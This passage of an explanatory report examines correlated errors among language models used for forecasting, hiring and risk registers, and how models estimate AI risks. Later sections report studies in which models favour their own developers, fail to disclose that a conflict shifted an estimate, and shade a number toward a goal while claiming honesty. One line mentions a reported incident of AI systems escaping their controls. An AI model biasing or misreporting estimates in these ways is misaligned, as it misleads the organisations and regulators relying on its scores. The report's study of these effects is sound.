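The suspect questions are those that all three models answered correctly and with near certainty, perhaps because their training text contained the answers. On the rest, GPT-4o and Gemini barely beat a forecaster who always answers 50%. Excluding the suspect questions is a little harsh on the models, since some of the 154 may simply have been easy. The Metaculus crowd also had an advantage, because it could follow the news while a question was open. All three models are now well out of date.

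### What would unrelated forecasters score?

Both errors in each pair are measured against the same outcome, which by itself raises the correlation between them, so a correlation of 0.77 does not necessarily mean that the models copied one another.

Picture two people who know nothing about a question and toss separate coins to choose between 30% and 70%. If the event happens, both forecasts are too low. If it doesn't, both are too high. Their errors always point the same way, although neither forecast has anything to do with the other. For unrelated forecasts like these,

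expected correlation = *b*(1 − *b*) ÷ (*b*(1 − *b*) + *s*²)

Here *b* is the share of questions that resolve as yes, and *s* is the standard deviation of the forecasts, which is 0.2 for the coin-tossers. If 40% of questions resolve as yes, the expected correlation is 0.24 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.86, which is higher than the figure for the three models. Spiro doesn't report *b*, so the 40% is an assumption, but at 20% the expected correlation would still be 0.80.

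Forecasters who know something should have a lower error correlation than coin-tossers. If two forecasters were as accurate as Spiro's models, and their forecasts had nothing in common except that both leaned towards the truth, the same 40% would give an error correlation of about 0.84 with *s* at 0.2 and about 0.63 with *s* at 0.3. The models' 0.77 is between these values, so it doesn't show how much their forecasts have in common beyond leaning towards the truth. Calculating the correlation separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no would remove this problem.

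Spiro also compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that an earlier study by other researchers found among human forecasters. The comparison is fair only if that study measured errors the same way on similar questions.

### Hard questions make models look alike

None of this means the models are independent. Any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much they should agree, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the choice of baseline can determine the result.

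Two unrelated models can agree more often than their accuracy alone would suggest, because some questions are easier than others. Suppose each model gets 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. Based on accuracy alone, unrelated models would agree 68% of the time (both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%). But suppose both models always get the easier half of the questions right, and each gets 60% of the harder half right. Each still scores 80%, but they agree on every easy question and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. An analyst using the 68% baseline would report eight points of excess agreement between two unrelated models.

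Jo and colleagues applied this idea to 72 models that had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and to 451 models that had answered about 12,000 harder ones. The models looked strongly correlated when the baseline accounted only for each model's ability. When it also accounted for each question's difficulty, the correlations shrank a great deal, and some became slightly negative.

That correction can go too far, because analysts have to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model fails a question because of a shared blind spot, the question just looks hard. Strong monoculture is therefore the hardest to measure. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, and their similarity appeared only after the researchers added models from other developers. In the larger set, the researchers concluded that some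 monoculture existed, because the models clustered by developer and family rather than by subject. They could not tell whether it existed among the 72 models.

A water company that has missed a contamination risk should find out why before choosing a remedy. If nobody could have spotted the risk from the documents available, another developer's model will miss it too, and the company needs better information. If only one family of models tends to miss it, switching to a model from another family could help.

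### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The doubts raised by Jo and colleagues also apply here, since they later reanalysed largely the same data.

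Two models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they had the same developer, the same underlying design or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. An organization that buys two products with different names may therefore not get two independent assessments.

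The researchers explored the effect of such agreement by simulating 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the gap overstates the harm.

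In another simulation, firms did best at hiring the strongest applicants when they used the newest models, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random mix. Choosing worse models for variety can therefore do more harm than good.

### Do people make the same mistakes?

Staff might catch what the models miss, unless they have adopted the models' errors or already made the same ones. Spiro looked for evidence of both possibilities.

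The test for adopted errors used 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts, but it had also moved towards the actual outcomes. After allowing for the movement towards the outcomes, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. The best estimate was that the crowd moved about 2% of the way towards the models' forecasts, with a plausible range from −3% to 7%.

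This is weak evidence that the models don't influence people. If the true effect were 2%, a study of this size would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The forecasts also came from models that did not exist in February 2023, so nobody could have copied them. Metaculus users are unusually good forecasters, and they have less reason to defer to a chatbot than a risk manager has when filling in an unfamiliar category.

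To examine the other possibility, Spiro sorted questions into five subject areas and compared the average errors of the crowd and the models. On questions from before ChatGPT, these averages had a correlation of 0.87. On technology, for example, both overestimated the chance of events by 25 percentage points. Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from human writing. On later questions the correlation was −0.28, but there were only 60 of them, so the change could easily be due to chance.

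The inference is plausible, but here too the crowd and the models were judged on the same outcomes. If unusually few of the technology events happened, both would look too optimistic about technology. The models' averages also appear to cover both periods, and about three-quarters of the questions come from the earlier one. That would make the models resemble the earlier crowd more than the later one, even if nobody's biases had changed.

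If models inherit human errors, a model trained on decades of engineers' reports will tend to repeat the engineers' omissions. Its agreement with the staff would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

### How many opinions is a panel worth?

Averaging several judges' opinions works because their errors partly cancel. When the errors overlap, less of them cancels. For *n* judges whose errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ between each pair,

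effective number of judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The effective number of judges is how many independent judges would give an equally precise average. Ten judges count as ten if the correlation ρ is 0, but as only one if ρ is 1. For any ρ above 0, the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, however many judges are added.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, used the formula to study AI agents that bet on the answers to questions. They measured how often copies of the same model erred together in four families of small models, and found an average correlation of 0.679. Ten such agents count as

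10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.679) ≈ 1.4 judges

In markets made up of copies of one Llama model, increasing the number of agents from 5 to 40 left the effective number of independent agents between 1.4 and 1.5. The markets answered 66% to 70% of the questions correctly, no better than a single agent's 70%. The questions were about popular misconceptions, where agents are likely to make the same mistakes, so their errors might be less correlated on ordinary questions.

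For Spiro's three models, the formula gives an effective number of 1.2 judges, slightly fewer than the 1.3 in the paper. But it would give only 1.1 for the two coin-tossers and a third one. Averaging their forecasts would hardly help, as the formula implies, but that is because none of them knows anything. A low effective number therefore does not prove that judges think alike.

Part of the similarity between copies seems to come from a late stage of training, in which developers teach a model to favour the better-rated of two answers. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same models before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so most buyers would probably accept the extra similarity.

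### A better ranking that leaves everyone worse off

Two organizations can end up worse off after both switch to the same more accurate model, even though each gains by switching. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms hiring from the same pool of applicants. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm can rely on its own reviewer or on an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

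Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. One applicant is excellent and the others are ordinary. The algorithm ranks the excellent applicant first 80% of the time, and each firm's reviewer does so 60% of the time. Otherwise, they rank that applicant last. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant.

| | Rival uses its own reviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
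| Firm uses its own reviewer | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and each has a 40% chance. If both had kept their reviewers, each would have had a 42% chance. A mistake by the shared algorithm affects both firms, whereas a second reviewer may notice someone the first one missed.

The effect disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. In this example, an accuracy above 84% would make both firms better off. The effect also depends on how errors arise. In one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm never does harm. The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated were mostly small. In a case with three firms and four applicants, each firm's average result was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another case, the loss was about 4%.

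Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms acting in their own interest will together get at least half of the best possible total, for any number of firms and sources of advice. The proof assumes that every source is more likely than not to rank the better of two candidates first. If the rankings are badly biased, there may be no limit on the loss.

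Two companies can list the same danger in their risk registers, whereas they can't hire the same person. A company that uses a better model therefore has a better register, whatever the other companies use. The problem that shared models cause in hiring applies to risk registers only where one company's discovery would have helped the others.

### Twenty registers with the same gap

Such discoveries are common because companies buy the same equipment. Suppose 20 water companies all use a faulty type of contamination sensor, and each has a 20% chance of leaving the fault off its register.

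| How the companies' errors arise | Average number that miss it | Chance that all 20 miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4 | About 1 in 100 trillion |
| Half from a shared blind spot | 4 | 1 in 10 |
| Identically | 4 | 1 in 5 |

In the middle row, there is a 10% chance that the danger falls in a blind spot all the companies share, and any other misses are independent.

An auditor who checked only average accuracy could not tell these three situations apart. No single company has a reason to care which one it is in, because its own chance of missing the danger is always 20%. The harm falls on customers, insurers and regulators. If the companies' errors are independent, at least one company will almost certainly notice the fault and can warn the manufacturer, but if the errors are identical, there is a one in five chance that none will. With identical errors, a regulator who compares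 the registers will also see all 20 companies agree.

The first row makes human judgement look better than it is, since engineers learn from the same textbooks and follow the same standards, so they may miss the same dangers. A shared model may also miss fewer dangers. If it missed 10% instead of 20%, an average of two companies would overlook the sensor instead of four, but there would be a one in ten chance that all 20 did. That is plainly an improvement for a local matter such as an office lease, but it may not be for a fault that could contaminate 20 water supplies at once.

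If companies use the same model and it tends to score risks lower than experts do, as all five models did in the Brazilian study, those with the same cut-off will also drop similar entries from their registers. Public health faces a similar problem because more than a hundred countries use the WHO's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) system to look for outbreaks.

### Polling several models

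The obvious remedy is to ask more than one model. In *Standard-Oriented Architecture for AI-Powered Information Security Risk Management*, Chalyi, Driaunys and colleagues (2026) gave five chatbots the same template for a company security policy and asked each for the ten most likely risks. Experts then sorted the answers into 17 themes.

| Chatbots that named the theme | Themes |
|---|---|
| 5 | Access control, insiders, suppliers, software patching, incident response, data handling, physical security |
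| 4 | Remote access |
| 3 | Insecure software development |
| 2 | Business continuity |
| 1 | Phishing, denial of service, unauthorized equipment and four others |

Only ChatGPT listed phishing, which few security teams would leave out. The limit of ten risks explains some of the omissions. The agreement on seven themes may come partly from the policy, since all five chatbots read the same document. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot also both ran on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, so the five were not entirely independent.

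Chalyi and colleagues propose accepting a risk when, for example, four of the five models agree on it, and sending disputed risks to people. Under that rule, eight of the 17 themes would be accepted without review and people would review the other nine. Human review is essential because a company that kept only the agreed risks can miss dangers more often than one that used a single model. Suppose each model has a 50% chance of identifying a certain danger, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one identifies it is 97%, but the chance that at least four do is only 19%.

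When staff are looking for dangers, they should keep any that a model names, even though this makes the list longer. When they are scoring dangers already on the list, averaging the models' scores makes more sense. The proposed system shows the models one another's answers before the final vote. This may correct some mistakes, but it may also persuade the one model that was right to change its answer, so staff should look at the first-round answers too.

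One model is a less reliable check on another when both make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade other models gave too much credit to those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one.

Before paying for a second model, a company can test whether it catches dangers the first one misses. Staff could take 100 past incidents, remove the outcomes and see which dangers each model fails to list. If each model misses 20 and the misses are unrelated, both will miss about four of the same ones. If they share 15, the second model would catch only five of the first one's 20 misses. Those 15 may just be hard to spot, but the second model would add little either way.

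### Different prompts and different data

Changing the instructions costs less than adding a model. Begin and colleagues compared several ways of varying a panel of ten agents.

| Panel | Correlation of errors | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| One model, same instructions | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| One model, a range of temperatures | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| One model, ten different roles | 0.44 | 2.1 |
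| Two families of models | 0.40 | 2.2 |

The roles included a sceptic and a subject expert. Varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Assigning roles caused no such loss and did nearly as well as adding a second family of models, but the best panel of ten was still equivalent to little more than two independent judges. Varying prompts adds variety across an industry only if companies write their own. If a software vendor builds ten roles into its product, every client gets the same ten.

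Local data could make a bigger difference, though nobody seems to have measured this for risk registers. In the experiments on shared errors, every model got the same questions or the same document. Real companies would give a model their own complaints and fault logs, such as a record of two sensor failures, so one shared model might produce quite different registers for them. The benefit shrinks if the model mostly reads general reports from insurers, as the assistant at Inclus did, or if it overlooks the same kind of evidence at every company.

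Organizations that share a model can also divide the work of checking it. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms with a common algorithm can do much better overall if they act strategically on its ranking instead of just following it. Similarly, 20 water companies that share a model could split up the risks it ranks low, with each company investigating a different few.

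### Training models to fail separately

Developers could also build several models that are less likely to fail on the same items. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows that whether this is possible with only one set of training data depends on where the errors come from.

Some errors come from chance in training, such as the random numbers a model starts with, so another model trained on the same data may succeed where the first failed. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a certain class of learning methods, the chance of every model failing on the same item falls rapidly as the number of models grows.

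Other errors come from gaps in the data, and training more models on the same data won't fix them. Suppose one incident report in 1,000 describes a rare valve fault. A random set of 1,000 reports has a 37% chance of containing no example of the fault, in which case no model trained on that set would see one. With 5,000 reports, the chance falls below 1%. A developer would do better to collect five times as many reports than to train five models on the original 1,000.

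This mathematical result is about simple yes-or-no classifiers, and a risk team can't retrain a commercial language model. But the team can ask a similar question about its own data. If nobody has reported a certain kind of fault, a panel of models given the same reports is unlikely to find it.

### Separate lists by people

Lists that staff write without a model's help bring in knowledge that is not in the documents. They also don't have to be very good to make a large difference across an industry. Suppose all 20 companies use the same model, which has a 20% chance of missing the faulty sensor. If the model misses it, each company's staff have a 50% chance of naming the sensor on their own list. If the staff errors are independent across companies, the lists reduce the chance that all 20 companies miss the sensor from one in five to about one in five million.

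Even if only five of the 20 companies made a list, the chance would fall to one in 160. The five would have to tell the other 15 what they had found, and companies may hesitate to share a weakness or put it in writing for a regulator. The calculation is also accurate only if the five staffs don't tend to miss the same risks. An industry could improve its odds by choosing companies with equipment of different ages and engineers from different backgrounds.

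### What financial regulators have said

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many lenders judged loans in similar ways. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, whom Kleinberg and Raghavan quote, wrote that these "converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed".

Regulators now worry that AI could produce a similar failure, but they have little data. For *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, received survey replies from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Most collected some data on the use of AI, but only a few looked for signs that it was making firms act alike. The board found little evidence so far that AI-driven correlations affect markets, and no direct way to measure them. However, it cited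 a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and prices, which suggests that some investors already depend on the same tool.

As a rough substitute, the Financial Stability Board proposed counting how many institutions use each popular model and each source of training data. Such counts would go out of date quickly, and fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year. None collected it more often. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) had already argued that monitoring AI risks would need a flexible approach.

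The warnings became more frequent in autumn 2026. In a speech in Frankfurt, European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde discussed the danger that firms with similar models would react in the same way (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, 2026). Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks were using generative AI by then, though Lagarde said most uses still involved limited autonomy. Two weeks later, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

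In November, the European Central Bank published research on banks' and asset managers' reliance on a small number of AI providers. The research found that firms can face shared risks even when they use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). If one bank uses a model to score loans and another uses it to draft a risk register, both could underestimate the same danger.

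A regulator would find it easier to count the models behind risk registers than those used in financial markets, because it often has the registers already. It could ask each company which model and version helped to write its register, including any model built into software the company bought. If most registers depended on one model, the regulator could pay a few experienced people to list the industry's dangers without using that model, and then check for any that are missing from all the registers.

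## Language models estimating the risks of AI

A register that a language model helps to write may need an entry about the model. The water company could add a thirteenth risk, "AI model leaves a danger off this register", and have the model score it with the other twelve. The model would then be scoring a risk that it creates. A manager rating the harm their own department might cause would at least declare a conflict of interest. The conflict is less obvious when a model scores the risk of attacks by criminals who use AI, or of a fault in a product made by the model's developer.

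Nobody seems to have tested language models' estimates of AI risks on a real register. The closest evidence comes from two studies in which language models stood in for experts and estimated how much AI helps cyber attackers. In one study, a model's answers resembled those of an expert panel, but in the other, the models' totals were far lower than the experts'.

### Experts, real and simulated

AI-assisted attacks are too new to have left a reliable record of damage, so researchers ask experts to estimate the damage. The usual procedure is the Delphi method, which the American research institute RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and writes an estimate, with reasons, before seeing anyone else's. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers in the next round. A study with three rounds typically takes three or four months.

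*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* used a variant in which the experts also meet to discuss their first estimates. Many of the researchers were from the AI risk group SaferAI. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the procedure. Nine of the 43 security experts the team approached agreed to take part. They estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert had to supply 50 best guesses per round, with ranges and reasons.

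For the project's eight other scenarios, the team used only models to estimate the effect of AI. It wrote descriptions of five imaginary security specialists and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer once as each. A human expert then reviewed the results for implausible figures.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, stayed closer to the original method. A model acting as facilitator gave their five personas an anonymous summary, and the personas then revised their estimates. The researchers ran one panel on GPT-5.1 and another on Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz was also an author of the SaferAI study.)

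They began by repeating a 2025 study by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, in which two panels of experts estimated an attacker's chance of developing working malware with an AI model's help. Without AI, the chance was 25%. The experts made an estimate for each of five security puzzles, assuming that puzzle was the hardest the AI could solve.

| Panels compared | Average difference in percentage points |
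|---|---|
| Human panel A and human panel B | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.1 and human panel A | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and human panel A | 12.8 |

GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of human panel A's, while the two human panels were 16.6 points apart. The comparison with panel A is the more favorable one, because GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from panel B. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates but ranked the risks in the same order.

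In the SaferAI study, the models' probabilities were also close to the experts', but the models' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the team combined the estimates into a yearly total, the experts' estimates of how much AI adds to the damage were much larger than the models', in some cases more than ten times as large.

### How modest differences multiply

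A total like this is the product of several estimates. Here is an invented example.

| | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 40 | 20 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 400 | 200 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected damage each year | $960 million | $96 million |

The models' estimates of the quantities are half the experts', and their estimated success rate is only two percentage points lower, but their total is a tenth as large. In a risk register, a total that much smaller could easily lower the entry's impact rating by a step or more. If the models had estimated fewer attackers than the experts but more damage, the differences would have partly cancelled out.

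An attacker has to get through every stage of an attack, so the success rate is the product of the chances of success at each stage. With eight stages, an 80% chance at each gives a success rate of 17%, and lowering that chance to 75% cuts the success rate to 10%.

The experts also gave more weight to extreme outcomes, especially for more capable AI, but the models' ranges showed no such pattern. This matters because rare disasters can account for most of the average damage. Suppose that each year there is a 90% chance of $1 million in damage and a 10% chance of $50 million. The average is $5.9 million. Someone who puts the bad case at $10 million gets an average of $1.9 million, even with the same estimate for a typical year.

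In two of the scenarios without a human panel, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the models' figures oddly implied that the AI of late 2025 reduced the damage. One reason given in the models' output was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the models had also narrowed the ranges around the original estimates, which lowered the averages.

### The same questions put to other models

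Lorenz and Fritz also gave the SaferAI study's ransomware questions to their own panels. These are the final median answers for the most capable AI.

| | Starting figure, without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts in total | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

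Multiplying medians gives only a rough total, but Claude Opus 4.1's total is about 13 times the experts'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tended to give lower quantities than the experts for the same scenario. Because two models from one developer differed from the experts in opposite directions, the SaferAI result doesn't show that models in general underestimate the risks of AI.

Personas made less difference than the choice of model, so a panel of five personas on one model mostly reflects that model's estimates. In the first round, different personas on one model were 2.4 percentage points apart on average, and the same persona on different models was 4.8 points apart. After the facilitator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models shrank only to 4.4.

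One gap between the models' and the experts' estimates came from an ambiguous question. The briefing gave an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay, and a payment rate of 30%. The human experts started from $550,000, while four of the five personas on each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the experts'. The largest gap in the SaferAI study was 70%, the same as the difference between $550,000 and $165,000, so the wording may have lowered the models' total there too.

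The discussion round made the misreading worse. One Claude persona had started from the right figure, but it cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after the facilitator's summary showed that it was an outlier.

The two studies also combined answers differently. Lorenz and Fritz compared medians, which don't depend on how extreme the highest answer is, whereas the SaferAI total averages over every expert's full range. The experts' first-round average for the number of attackers was 52, compared with a final median of 30.

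None of this shows which total is right. Lorenz and Fritz checked their panels against the success rates of AI agents in published security tests, and the average errors of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. But those panels could see how other agents had done on the same test, and nobody has comparable figures for criminals. The models agreed with people less as the estimates moved further from known figures, so the choice of model probably matters most for AI harms that have not happened yet.

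### Trackers of AI incidents

Models also classify public records of harm caused by AI, which a risk team might consult when scoring its own AI risks. MIT's AI Incident Tracker covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, whose staff review reports from the public and from specialists. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the tracker sends each incident to Claude twice. The first time, Claude summarizes the reports, lists the harms and assigns a type of risk and a cause. The second time, it rates the severity of the harm in ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and invasion of privacy. For this rating, Claude receives only the list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes.

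Early spot-checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more careful check. Two reviewers independently rated ten incidents and then agreed on a final rating for each, and the team compared eight models' ratings with these. The reviewers' independent severity ratings had an agreement score of only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models scored at least as high against the final ratings.

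That comparison probably overstates how well the models did, because they had to match answers that two people had settled by discussion, which should contain fewer slips than one reviewer's first attempt. On a different rating, the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' mistakes and suggest clearer instructions, and Opus 4.6 scored best with those instructions. But the team developed and tested the instructions on the same ten incidents. It plans a larger study that holds some incidents back for testing.

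The MIT AI Risk Initiative says on its incident-browsing page that the tool's agreement with experts is comparable to agreement between two experts. On the tracker's main page, *How is AI harming us?*, the team warns that it has not completed a systematic validation study. Because the comparison is based on ten incidents, the warning is a better guide to the tool's reliability.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, automates more of the work. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process that starts with about 1,000 news events related to AI. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, discards those that look irrelevant. GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have. It also labels the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, then uses three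 articles from highly ranked news outlets to summarize the event and assign a severity. It also merges reports of the same event.

Between 10 and 30 incidents and hazards a day remain. The OECD doesn't verify the news reports, and in describing its method it mentions no human check of the models' labels and no sampling of the events they discard. It may have changed models since then.

Both trackers therefore have a possible conflict of interest. Claude rates incidents that involve its developer, Anthropic, and OpenAI's models decide whether a story about OpenAI counts as an incident. The ten incidents in MIT's check are far too few to show whether this affects the ratings. In September 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* did list a story about OpenAI and Anthropic systems that had escaped their controls, and classified it as an "incident" rather than a "hazard", but one example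 can't rule out bias.

### Do models favour their own developers?

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) suggests that some language models favour the company that made them. In its preregistered experiments, 21 models from seven AI companies discussed 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own company's troubles more favourably than other companies'. The study found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

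The published examples come from the most extreme answers. In one, a customer had waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and Claude Opus 4.7 advised the user to keep the subscription. The average effect was much smaller. For xAI it was 0.15, on a scale where 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the model's own company and entirely unfavourable answers about other companies. Google's Gemini helped choose the stories, which might have affected Google's result, although outside experts suggested some stories that the search had missed.

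Asking a model for a probability comes closer to a risk score than measuring how favourable its tone is. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that the AI bubble would pop, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular company, a detail that has no bearing on the right answer.

| Developer | Discussing its bad news | Chance that the AI bubble pops |
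|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Favoured its own company | Lower when the investment was in Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Favoured its own company | No bias |
| Google | No evidence of bias | Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly biased against Google |

Claude's responses often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed that the conflict had changed the estimate. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude, which probably makes it look worse than the other models. They describe many of the effects as small.

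Betley and colleagues also had coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to answers labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on one of two sets of answers. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

### Do models favour AI in general?

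The evidence in this section is less directly about risk scoring. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* that models often recommend AI when people ask what to study or invest in. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%. A model that overrates AI might underestimate its dangers, or it might overestimate what criminals can do with it.

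Other results don't fit a simple preference for AI. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) compares the opinions that models state about algorithms with the choices they make, and finds inconsistent biases. Kauk's survey of 241 models put the existential risk from AI at 10%, so models are not uniformly reassuring about AI.

Models can also give low estimates for risks unrelated to AI. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of melting ice sheets, both models' median estimates of sea level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about half the experts'. The five models in the Brazilian study rated an ordinary supplier's security risks lower than professionals did. To show a bias in favour of AI, researchers would have to find that models underrate AI risks more than they underrate comparable risks.

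### Text, training or self-interest

A language model might give an AI risk a low score because its training text contains more praise than criticism of AI or of a particular company, or because later training rewarded calm, reassuring answers. The model could also be acting as if it had a stake in the result, which is enough to count as "self-interest" here, even without feelings or a plan.

A general habit of reassurance would have lowered both of Claude's estimates, so it can't explain why the estimate changed with the name of the company. But a developer could have trained its model to be reassuring about that developer in particular. Finke and Casper leave open whether the companies created the bias deliberately, accidentally, or not at all.

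Training text about a company can't fully explain a model's preference for its own developer either. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models that they were a different model, and the models then preferred that model's developer to their own. The same happened with an invented model, Kingo, and its invented developer, Ramp AI, even though there was no training text about them.

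That result still doesn't establish self-interest. People usually speak well of their employers, and a model that has learned this from text could apply it to any role it is given. Failing to disclose a bias doesn't prove a motive either, since a model may be unable to detect its own bias.

Values other than company loyalty can also affect an estimate. Betley and colleagues asked models how many spots all living giraffes have, and added that an answer below 40 million would send a donation to a good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while insisting that it was being honest. A model trained to take AI safety seriously might similarly raise a risk score, so bias could either raise or lower the scores in a register.

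A better test would use register entries that describe the same failure in an AI product and in ordinary software. Researchers could vary the developer's name and, in half the runs, tell the model that a high risk score would make the customer cancel its contract.

- If models have a general habit of reassurance, they should score every version low.
- If the training text is responsible, companies with good press should get lower scores whatever identity the model has.
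- If the model's own developer gets lower scores mainly when a contract is at stake, the result would look more like self-interest, though a model playing a loyal employee might do the same.

### Getting a second score

An organization can take precautions before it knows the cause. The easiest is to have another developer's model score the entries about AI. This takes little time or money. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the malware study with GPT-5.1 in five minutes for $1.69. A second model can expose a bias toward one company but not a bias that most models share, and models from different developers often make the same mistakes. A rival's model may also score too harshly, as the grading experiment suggests.

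Staff could also replace the developer's name with "Company A", or score the entry twice with the names swapped. That works for a billing fault but less well for a famous incident, which a model would recognize anyway. Hiding the name can remove relevant information, such as a supplier's record of past failures.

A panel of human experts has no developer, but it has other limits. Specialists at a workshop recorded in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that few people know both AI and the field at risk. They still thought policymakers would trust human judgement more, and they warned of "epistemic circularity" when AI systems supply the estimates of AI risk. Experts may also have interests of their own if they work for an AI company or have built a career on warning about one. They make mistakes too. One of the nine experts in the SaferAI study gave a figure for attacks with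 AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting value.

The water company can't convene nine experts for one line of its register, but it could ask two people who understand the system to score the thirteenth risk before they see the model's score. It could also have another developer's model score the risk. If the scores fall on both sides of the cut-off, the board should see the entry with all the scores.
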